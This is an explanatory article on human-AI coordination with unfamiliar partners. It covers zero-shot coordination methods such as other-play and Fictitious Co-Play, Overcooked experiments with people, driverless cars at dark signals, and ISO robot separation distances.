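# Coordinating with Unfamiliar Partners: Human-AI Teaming in Factories, on Roads and in Homes

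## What it means to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner

Human-AI teaming is work in which people and an AI system pursue a shared task and each depends on what the other does. In a factory, a robot arm holds a bracket while a worker who joined the shift that morning drives in the screws. On a road, a driverless car comes to a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. In a home, a robot puts away the dishes while a resident tidies the same kitchen and leaves the big pan on the stove, where it is always kept. Each machine may be good at its own part of the job, but it has never worked with these particular people, and that can be enough to spoil the shared task.

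The worker, the officer and the resident are unseen partners, meaning people or machines that an AI system must work with but did not meet in training. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies expert committee defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own role, so sharing a space is not enough to make one. An AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and if it and the other members depend on each other's work. It need not resemble a person, and the committee points out that people and animals make good teams.

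The machine chooses its next action from what it observes, using a rule called a policy. This rule is usually learned, and it is shaped by the habits of the partners the machine trained with, which are often simulated. Some of those habits are conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways to do a joint task, and it succeeds only if both partners use it. The standard example is driving on the right. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) note in *ConventionPlay* that sharing this convention lets drivers avoid collisions without knowing where the others are going.

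When the convention is in doubt, the system needs a partner model, an estimate of what its partner wants, knows and will do next. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes the dominant way to update this estimate. The designer supplies a set of partner types, each a guess at how some kind of partner behaves, and the system raises the probability of the types that best predicted what the partner just did. Suppose the kitchen robot starts with two equally likely types, residents who leave the pan out nine times in ten and residents who do so one time in ten. After one evening with the pan left on the stove, the odds are nine to one in favour of the first type. The method assumes that every newcomer fits one of the types, so the estimate will be wrong for a resident who leaves the pan out only on weekdays.

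### The ad hoc teamwork challenge

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) turned the problem into a formal challenge for AI researchers. It opens with a human example. A cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers run to help. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check that the victim is breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who has trained in first aid, and they do not all speak the same language. The strangers all want the same outcome, but they have never had a chance to agree on who does what.

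Researchers use the term ad hoc teamwork for the challenge of building an agent (a program or robot that acts on its own) that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" without prior coordination. Stone and colleagues added the condition that every teammate must be individually capable of contributing to the task, so that if the team fails, the reason should be how its members worked together rather than incompetence.

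They also proposed a way to test a single agent by its team's performance. An evaluator starts with a pool of agents, each of which can do the job in at least some team. The evaluator draws a task and a team that performs it adequately, replaces one member at random with the candidate, and records how the team does. After many such draws, the evaluator compares the total with that of a rival candidate who filled the same gaps.

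Mirsky and colleagues list the field's usual assumptions. The agent cannot train with its teammates or agree on roles beforehand, and it may influence them but cannot reprogram them. All team members share a common goal, though they may also have individual aims that do not conflict with it. A robot maker is in much the same position with the workers on a factory shift, whom it can neither retrain nor replace. Real settings can be harder. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments*, Ribeiro (2025) studies agents that join a team without knowing which task it is performing and sometimes without seeing what their teammates do.

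Zero-shot coordination, a closely related idea, means working well with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter. Researchers who use the term usually ask which training method developers should all adopt so that their separately trained products can work together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of driverless cars from different firms that meet in new traffic situations every day.

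An ad hoc agent has to work with whatever teammates it gets, but it can often learn about them as they work together. Although a zero-shot agent in the strict sense has no time to adjust, its designer may assume that the partner's designer was also trying to build something easy to work with. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives the same reward. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, distinguish the problems more sharply, because the two can require different actions in the same game. Their example is a game about levers.

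### Ten levers

Two strangers who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. When the levers are unlabeled and each is worth 1.0, the players can only guess, and they score 0.1 on average. Hu and colleagues then reduced the value of just one lever to 0.9.

Self-play trains a system with copies of itself as partners. In this game, it ends with both copies pulling the same 1.0 lever, say the fourth, and scoring the maximum every time. A second developer who runs the same program from a different random start may end up with a system that pulls the seventh. Pairing the two developers' systems is an example of cross-play, a test that pairs systems, or a system and a person, that did not train together. The chance that both runs settled on the same one of the nine 1.0 levers is 1/9, so the pair scores 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11, on average. They would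 have scored 0.9 if both had pulled the 0.9 lever, but self-play never settles on that lever because two copies that can already agree score more with a 1.0 lever.

Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, changes what training rewards. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the expected score when policy π₁ works with policy π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers among themselves but must leave the 0.9 lever in place. A policy that pulls the fourth lever therefore trains with a partner who is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and it averages 0.11. A policy that pulls the 0.9 lever has a partner who does the same under every relabelling, so it averages 0.9, and other-play chooses it. In practice,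 the programmer gives each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode.

Whether the 0.9 lever is the best choice depends on the partner. If a share p of partners would choose it and the rest spread themselves evenly over the other nine, it earns 0.9p on average and any other lever earns (1 − p)/9. The two are equal when p is about 0.11, so the 0.9 lever is the better choice once more than roughly one partner in nine would choose it. No partner trained by self-play would. That is why, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, the best ad hoc agent for a population of self-play agents picks at random among the 1.0 levers, while the best zero-shot agent always chooses the 0.9 lever.

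Partners who can talk could solve the lever game with one sentence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) accepts that better communication will prevent many failures of this kind, but expects some to remain where decisions must be made in a split second or communicating takes too many resources. It adds that agents must first know what they need to agree on. Partners can also coordinate through practice. Treutlein and colleagues describe an older method in which agents choose at random among equally good actions until they happen to match. With nine equal levers, the first match takes nine rounds on average. A kitchen robot could spend nine evenings finding a match, but a car with an ambulance behind it has no time for repeated attempts.

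### Why the training score hides the problem

A self-play run doesn't reveal this weakness because its data doesn't include what other developers' agents do. The agent scores 1.0 with its copy, the maximum, and would score the same if every other developer had also settled on the fourth lever. More training only makes the pair choose that lever more reliably.

Hu and colleagues found the same thing in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. They trained twelve agents with one self-play method, varying only the network design and the random start. The agents averaged 23.97 with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. With other-play added to the training, agents averaged 23.93 with copies and 15.32 with unfamiliar partners. Someone who tested the agents only with their training partners would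 have seen almost no difference between the two methods, and might have chosen the worse one because it scored 0.04 points higher.

The failures occurred because each agent used a private code that worked well with its usual partners but that its new partner didn't share. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner took the hint to mean that it should play the second.

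Cross-play among machines is easy to run, but it can overstate how well an agent will play with people. Hu and colleagues recruited twenty members of a board game club and had each of them play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Yet the same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random start. The sample is small and the researchers call the numbers preliminary, though experimenters have since tested similar agents with people in the cooking game Overcooked.

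Other-play has limits. Someone must specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, which is easy for card colours but hard for a kitchen. Treutlein and colleagues proved that several incompatible policies can tie for best under other-play, so developers would still need to agree in advance on how to break the tie, which is the kind of agreement other-play was meant to avoid. People also bring outside knowledge, and might distinguish levers that the game treats as identical by which is nearest or which is red. Sriraman and colleagues doubt that people reliably settle on the choices other-play would favour, even where such choices exist, because personal context and past interactions shape the conventions they use.

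The usual alternative is to train with a varied set of partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports the criticism that the resulting agents adapt little beyond what those partners did. Sriraman and colleagues add that if every training partner sticks to one convention, the agent learns always to give way, following a clumsy routine even when its partner could easily have switched to a better one. Their example is a new cook in a professional kitchen, who can fit in with the existing division of work or suggest a different one, depending on what the others can do. They therefore include some training partners that can follow several conventions, so the agent has to find out how flexible its partner is.

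### Sorting coordination failures from the rest

A coordination failure is a bad joint result that occurs when one party mispredicts, misreads or fails to signal to the other, although each could do its own part. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an example. The experimenters trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old language model, on US driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. In simulated scenes, each copy followed its own rules, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%). Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters chose conflicting rules deliberately, so the failure rate does not predict how often this would happen on real roads, but the experiment does isolate the effect of the conflict.

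Outside the laboratory, the cause of a failure is rarely so clear. The cause is probably poor coordination if the same system would have succeeded with a partner who behaved like its training partners, and if better sensing alone would not have prevented the failure.

Treutlein and colleagues imagine robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Self-play settles on one side at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time. This is a coordination failure because each robot would have passed its own copy safely, and sharper cameras would not help, since the robots already see each other. A robot arm that drops a bracket no matter who it is working with does not have a coordination problem and needs a better gripper. The same is true of an arm that bumps a worker because its camera lost a black sleeve against a black bench, since better sensing would have been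 enough to prevent it.

Failures to respond to hand signals are harder to classify. A car that drives past an officer's raised palm may have missed the palm, or it may have detected it but had no rule for what it means when the light is green. The two failures look identical to a bystander. Both involve something that did not happen, so telling them apart usually takes recordings from the car or a rerun in simulation, and outsiders seldom have either.

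A partner's command of language does not determine whether it can coordinate. The National Academies describe a study in which a synthetic teammate helped people to control a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages with them in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate which information they would need. They had to keep asking for it, which slowed the work on each target. The people then gradually adopted the machine's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. Although the messages were getting through, the synthetic teammate lacked a usable model of what its partners would want next.

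### Safe around people, and still a poor partner

A robot arm at an assembly station that stops whenever a person comes within two metres will never hit anyone who approaches while it is moving, provided that its sensors and brakes work. It will also never help to fit a bracket, because the worker has to come within two metres to drive the screws. To coordinate with the worker, the arm has to estimate what they are about to do and move in a way they can anticipate, whereas stopping only requires it to detect a person. Good coordination doesn't guarantee safety either, since a worker and an arm that pass parts quickly and smoothly may be leaving too little room for a mistake.

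The stopped arm in the factory does no harm beyond the lost work, but a machine that stops on a road is an obstacle. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out of action across much of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and mostly this worked. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) quotes a company statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request a confirmation check before they go. These requests piled up during the power cut, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, with some robotaxis blocking others.

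Each of those pauses looks cautious for a single car considered alone. The problem seems to be partly one of sensing, since Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars more information about outages. That should reduce the hesitation, but it would not by itself tell a car which of its neighbours has to move first.

Poor coordination can cause worse harm than a traffic jam. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) reports that a Waymo car standing across the road held up emergency crews after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on March 1, 2026, until a police officer moved it. In July the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers that driverless cars must support emergency crews and "get out of the way". Braking alone is not enough, because the car has to work out where the ambulance is heading and which side of the road its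 driver expects to find clear.

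## A cooking game: agents trained with copies of themselves meet people

Researchers can't stage thousands of meetings between a driverless car and an ambulance, so much of what they know about unfamiliar partners comes from Overcooked, a 2016 video game in which players control cooks who share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified two-player version, which has become one of the most widely used tests of how well an AI agent works with a person.

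The kitchen is a small grid. A cook fetches three onions, one at a time, and puts them in a pot. The soup takes 20 time steps to cook, and then a player has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a player can move one square, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Both players see the whole kitchen but cannot talk. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that if both try to enter the same square at once, neither moves, so the cooks can block each other.

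Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other. Coordination Ring is a loop where cooks walking in opposite directions meet head-on. Counter Circuit is a longer loop, and a good team passes onions across the counter in the middle instead of carrying them round. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can complete a soup alone. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to some of the jobs.

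### The 2019 experiment

By 2019, self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves, had produced agents that beat expert players at Go and several video games. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation, and used two tiny games to show why. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, or 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes its partner will play perfectly and picks the move that would then lead to 8 points, but if the partner blunders, the team gets 1, the worst result available. An agent that has only played with flawless copies of itself has never had to allow for a partner's mistakes.

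To test this with people, the researchers recruited 60 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant played in all five kitchens with the same kind of agent, and each game lasted 400 time steps. Some played with a self-play agent, others with an agent from a population of three that had trained with one another, and the rest with an agent trained with a model of human play.

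The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The paper charts the average scores without listing them, but the overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

Those tests leave out 41 games in which participants barely tried to cook and mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what would break it. With these games included, the advantage over self-play just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The excluded games matter for household robots, which will also meet people who behave this way, especially in homes with children.

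The advantage was also smaller with people than with a simulated human, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person was standing on it. The team's score rose only because participants learned the route and kept clear of it.

### How a soup goes wrong

One of the paper's examples begins with a finished soup in one pot and another pot that still needs an onion. The person is standing near the dishes and the finished soup, while the agent faces the unfilled pot. Because of where the counters are, the quickest plan is for the person to turn round and fetch an onion while the agent gets a dish and serves the soup. Instead, the person does the obvious thing and reaches for the nearest dish. The agent acts as though its partner will follow the quickest plan, so it keeps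 walking towards its own stack of dishes. If neither changes course, both will bring dishes for the same soup, and the other pot will still need an onion.

In Coordination Ring the failure is more physical. Suppose the agent is carrying an onion clockwise and meets a person coming the other way. Both try to step onto the same square, so neither moves. The agent tries the same step again, because its training partners always went clockwise and it has never practised letting anyone past. Carroll and colleagues saw such agents keep colliding with people until the human gave way.

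Coordination sometimes fails without a visible mistake. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, whereas people use both. The agent would stand waiting for the person to serve the soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one.

The agent receives an exact description of the kitchen at every step, so poor sensing cannot explain any of this. The agent can also do every job involved, and does them all when it plays with a copy of itself.

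### Training against an imitation of people

For their remedy in the 2019 experiment, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 long games between people for each kitchen, roughly 18,000 time steps, and divided them into two halves. From each half they built a clone of human play. The clone takes 64 numbers that describe the scene, such as the position of the nearest onion, and gives a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training raises the probability of whatever the person did in that situation. The researchers used one clone as a practice partner and kept the other as a stand-in for a person in simulated tests.

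The clones sometimes got stuck, repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made any clone act at random after three steps in the same place. They then trained a new agent alongside the practice clone by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by the score). In most kitchens, the agent had to start training with a copy of itself and gradually switch to the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the cooking.

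The resulting agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish, but when carrying onions it usually went whichever way the person was going.

Training an agent with a clone requires new human recordings for every kitchen, and each agent works in only one. The method also depends on how well the clone imitates people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit the clones were poor imitations, and the agents trained with them did less well. A clone also doesn't learn during a game, so the agent never practises with a partner who is adjusting to it.

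### Training against a crowd, including bad cooks

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trains agents without the recordings. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random start. It saves each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training, which gives 96 partners. The different starts produce different conventions, and the unfinished versions stand in for people who are still learning. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts.

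Including the unfinished versions made the biggest difference, and it required no extra training because they are by-products of training the finished ones. Paired with a clone of human play, agents trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game on average, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with finished partners. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with a changing series of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the other agents, which included self-play agents and agents trained with clones, and participants preferred it as a partner. One participant wrote that some of the other agents "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The comparison with clones may be a little unfair because the clones learned from only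 five recorded games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in 2019, although Strouse and colleagues report broadly comparable results from them.

Fictitious Co-Play needs 32 training runs before the main one, and another 32 for each new kitchen. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool. The pool also lacks one kind of variety, because every partner in it was trained to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomato soup, which then matched no order and earned no points.

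Later researchers deliberately tried to make the pool of training partners more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated or human play so that it can generate new partners. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), looks for partners that play well with their own copies but badly with one another, so that each represents a different convention. When 25 people played with the resulting agent in Coordination Ring, 2,349 of 5,000 observed situations matched a particular convention with a probability above 50%. The rest, slightly more than half, did not clearly match any, so a set of conventions may describe only part of what people do.

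### One partner, many kitchens

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent to work in any kitchen, to see whether self-play would then produce more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran this experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). To make each kitchen, their program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters pots, onions, dishes and serving counters around it, checks that the cooks can reach what they need, and rotates the result at random. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens.

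Cross-environment cooperation and Fictitious Co-Play have different training objectives. Let S(π, π′, m) be the expected score when policies π and π′ cook together in kitchen m, and let π_C be the policy in training. Fictitious Co-Play maximises the average of S(πᵢ, π_C, m) over many partners πᵢ in one kitchen, whereas cross-environment cooperation always pairs π_C with a copy of itself and maximises the average of S(π_C, π_C, mᵢ) over many kitchens mᵢ.

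Practice with a copy probably helps with strangers because a rule like "always use the top pot" is useless in a kitchen that has no top pot, so the agent has to learn to respond to where its partner is and what remains to be done. Jha and colleagues tested this idea on a small puzzle in which two players score when they stand on different green squares. Ordinary self-play agents fail at this with strangers, much as they do in the lever game. An agent trained on random arrangements scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement it had never seen, where a perfectly responsive player would score 0.955.

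When paired with people, cross-environment agents outscored population-trained ones, and participants rated them as better to cooperate with than any of the alternatives. Training took 3 billion time steps, or about five hours at the simulator's top speed on one graphics processor. Building the simulator takes more effort than training the agents. A program can rearrange a grid kitchen and check that soup can still be made, but building thousands of realistic factory floors is much harder.

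### Lost, or out of step?

The success of this method raises a doubt about why earlier agents failed. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that most failures in Overcooked occur because a new partner leads the agent into situations it never saw in training, where it has not learned to make soup, and not because the partners' conventions clash. They found that a person could derail some publicly available agents by leaving dishes on several counters. The agents still had everything they needed, but they stood in corners or repeatedly picked up the same onion and put it down.

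A toy game shows that agents trained in self-play can fail with new partners even when there is nothing to coordinate. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which animal she saw from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the two don't need to agree on a button. Yet a Bob trained in self-play learns only the bulbs that his own Alice uses, and guesses badly with another Alice. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every Alice.

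Gessler and colleagues then tested the idea in the kitchens. They trained ten self-play agents in the ordinary way and ten more from varied starting positions. To get those positions, they occasionally had different agents play together and saved every tenth moment of the game. Each agent then trained from these moments, still only with its own copy, so it could not develop shared conventions with the others.

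| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: with another agent | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

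In two kitchens there was hardly any problem to solve. Varied starts removed most of the problem in Forced Coordination and more than doubled the score with other agents in the two loop-shaped kitchens. But in Coordination Ring, where cooks must go round one way or the other, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. The test was also fairly easy, because the saved moments came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners. Each agent had therefore practised in the kinds of situation those partners create, while people may create other kinds.

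Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely. One of their agents was a planner, which works out the best joint plan from the current position, takes one step, and then plans again, so it doesn't need to have met a position in training. Paired with its own copy, it did better than the self-play agents, but with a clone of human play its score dropped far below that of a planner that had an accurate model of the clone. Much of the loss seemed to come from planning for a partner that moves as efficiently as possible, when human play is a lot slower. The researchers could run the planner in only two kitchens, but a lack of practice doesn't easily explain the result.

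Agents probably fail with people both because they reach situations they haven't practised and because they make wrong assumptions about their partner, and these problems need different remedies. Training from varied starting positions requires neither human recordings nor a large pool of partners, so it makes sense to try it first. Varying the starting position would also help to diagnose a failure. If an agent gets stuck with a person, the developer can restart the game from that moment with a copy of the agent in the person's place. If the two copies still can't make soup, the agent needs more varied practice. If they can, the problem was what the agent assumed about the person.

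Practice alone does not help when partners have to agree on something. Gessler and colleagues tested agents, but no people, in new kitchens where only one cook can see which soup to make and the wrong soup loses points. Self-play agents invent private codes to communicate the recipe, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one kitchen, where the only shared clue is whether a delivery succeeds, they averaged 145 with their own copies and −81 with other agents. Varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −55. Other-play reached −3 and Fictitious Co-Play reached 6, about what two cooks would score by doing nothing. In another kitchen, where the informed cook can reveal the recipe by starting to cook it, varied starts raised the score with other agents from 36 to 112.

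### Methods from 2026

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) produce varied partners with less computation. They pick a situation that arose in training, such as a cook standing on a certain square, and deduct points from a partner policy whenever it comes close to that situation, so the partner has to find another way to make soup. The agent they intend to use trains half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with these partners, and it gets no information about which situations they are penalized for. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a dish, would produce useless partners, so the method gradually blocks such situations less often.

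Their average scores with unfamiliar agents in four of the standard kitchens were:

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Cross-environment cooperation trails Fictitious Co-Play in three of the four kitchens, but this comparison does not include new kitchens, which are its strength. Scores from different laboratories cannot be compared directly. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents averaged 10 with strangers in this comparison and 138 in Gessler and colleagues' experiment.

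State blocking used 30 million training steps, a hundredth of what cross-environment cooperation needed, but Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment. In tests with 40 people, who did not know which agent they had, it scored highest in all five standard kitchens and had the fewest collisions per soup. Blocking mostly changes the routes that partners walk, so part of the gain may come from the wider practice that Gessler and colleagues describe. State blocking also seems to help with conventions. In a separate game, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, so they have to coordinate on who goes where. State blocking scored 957 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play.

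In a real kitchen, a partner is often out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) limited each player's view in a similar cooking game to the 7 × 7 squares around them. Their agent keeps estimating where its hidden partner is, based on how far the partner could have walked since it was last in view. It also keeps estimating what the partner is likely to do next. During training, the researchers' software corrects these estimates using a log of what the partner did, but in play the agent has only its own view.

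In a ring-shaped kitchen, this agent averaged 125.8 with unfamiliar partners, and the next best method averaged 77.3. In a forced-coordination kitchen, the lead was only 25.4 to 24.0, well within the margin of error. Switching off the estimates lowered scores most with the partners who were out of sight most often, as one would expect if the estimates were responsible for the agent's advantage. Yang and colleagues also had 66 people play with this agent and two others. The participants scored highest with this agent and ranked it first most often.

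Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) took the idea for *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* from the way strangers follow each other's gaze. At every step, each agent receives a map of the parts of the scene that its partner's network weights most heavily. Training rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. In a variant of the lever game, two players must choose the same one of five cards, and no card stands out. Other-play agents did no better than chance (20%), while agents with the attention signal matched unfamiliar partners 82% of the time after seven steps to settle on a card. The gain was smaller in one of the OvercookedV2 kitchens, where agents with the signal scored 132.2 points, compared with 116.8 for other-play.

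All of those partners were AI agents. A person can't send an attention map, and the nearest substitute would probably be a camera that tracks their eyes. It is not yet known whether the agents could use this signal.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, gave the practice partners human limitations. They used the game Lunar Lander, in which one player fires a spacecraft's main engine and the other fires its side thrusters. The simulated partners take 140 to 190 milliseconds to react, pause before they can act again, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. To compare playing styles, the researchers had twenty people play the game alone. The partners with human limitations differed from people by 4.12 and ordinary agents differed from people by 7.41, on a scale where two random halves of the human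 group differed by 1.19.

So the partners are more like people, though still quite different from them. Training with them has not yet produced a better teammate. Across four groups of simulated partners, agents trained this way scored an average of 250.8, against 251.7 for agents from ordinary population training and 244.4 for Fictitious Co-Play. No person has yet played alongside any of these agents. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people, which should also show whether agents that do well with unfamiliar machines do well with people. The whole field assumes they do, but Simmons and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested this directly.

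### What the kitchen leaves out

A cook in Overcooked fills exactly one square and never drops an onion. When two cooks collide, each loses about a fifth of a second and tries again. An agent can therefore bump into people thousands of times while it learns, and walking into somebody hurts its score no more than standing still. Nobody could train a robot arm this way beside a factory worker, because a collision could injure the worker.

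The players also can't speak, whereas people in a real kitchen would say who is getting the plates or that they dislike onions. Overcooked is therefore a good test of reading a partner's movements, but we can learn little from it about how often partners who can speak would have the same difficulty.

In the game, no cook has the right of way. When two cooks meet in the ring, either can back up, as long as one does. On a road, the law usually determines in advance who must yield, though a police officer can overrule it with a hand signal.

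## A robot and a worker sharing an assembly station

At a shared assembly station, a robot arm usually does the fetching and a person does the fitting. Suppose they are building small chairs. The arm picks up a bolt from a tray, holds it out over the bench and lets go when the worker takes it. It then fetches a screwdriver while the worker lines up the seat with the frame. Fetching is fairly easy to automate because the trays are always in the same place, while fitting needs fingers that can feel whether a thread has caught.

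The worker who has done this job for a year bolts on the seat first, takes parts with the right hand and is ready for the next bolt every ten seconds. An unfamiliar worker who takes over the shift may start with the back of the chair, so the robot arm brings the wrong bolt. A left-handed worker has to reach across the arm's path to take it. A worker with a shorter reach leans further over the bench, which brings their head closer to the gripper. One who is still learning may need twenty seconds for each bolt, so an arm that keeps to the ten-second rhythm will hold out the next one too early.

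None of these habits is a mistake, since the chair gets built either way. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, point out that each worker develops a highly individual way of doing manual tasks, so a robot whose model is finely tuned to one worker is unlikely to suit the next. In the cooking game, a mismatch like this meant that a team made less soup, but at an assembly station it can break somebody's hand. Factories therefore deal with safety first, in a way that requires no knowledge of the worker.

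### Safety rules that fit any worker

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers everything around it, including the gripper, the bench and the people nearby. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition of Part 2 in February 2025. This was the standard's first major revision since 2011, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, and it explicitly states requirements for safety controls that the old text only implied.

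A separate document, ISO/TS 15066, used to cover robots that share a space with people. The new Part 2 absorbs its content, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains, and describes three types of collaboration. In hand-guided control, the worker steers the arm directly. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between the person and the arm, and the arm has to slow down or stop before they get too close. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch people but has to move gently enough not to injure them.

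For speed and separation monitoring, the smallest permitted gap is the protective separation distance. ISO/TS 15066 gives it as a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can travel while the robot reacts and brakes, which is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the robot's reaction and stopping times. S_r is how far the robot travels while it reacts, and S_s is how far it travels while it brakes. C is an intrusion allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

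An example arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.4 seconds to stop. Unless the system measures how fast the person is moving, the designer has to assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, straight towards the arm. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in the half second the arm takes to react and stop. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it reacts and, if it brakes evenly, 0.2 metres while it stops. Adding 0.2 metres for the three allowances together gives 1.3 metres.

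More than half of that distance comes from the person's movement, but the designer can only control the robot. Slowing the arm helps twice, because it travels less far and also stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to get closer. If the same arm always brakes at the same rate, the distances (in metres) are:

| Arm speed | Person's travel | Arm's travel before reacting | Arm's stopping distance | Allowances | Total |
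|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.92 |

Even an arm that is barely moving needs 0.36 metres of separation, because the person can cover 0.16 metres in the reaction time and the allowances still apply. An arm that follows this rule therefore cannot place a bolt in a worker's palm. It has to stop with the bolt held out and let the worker come and take it.

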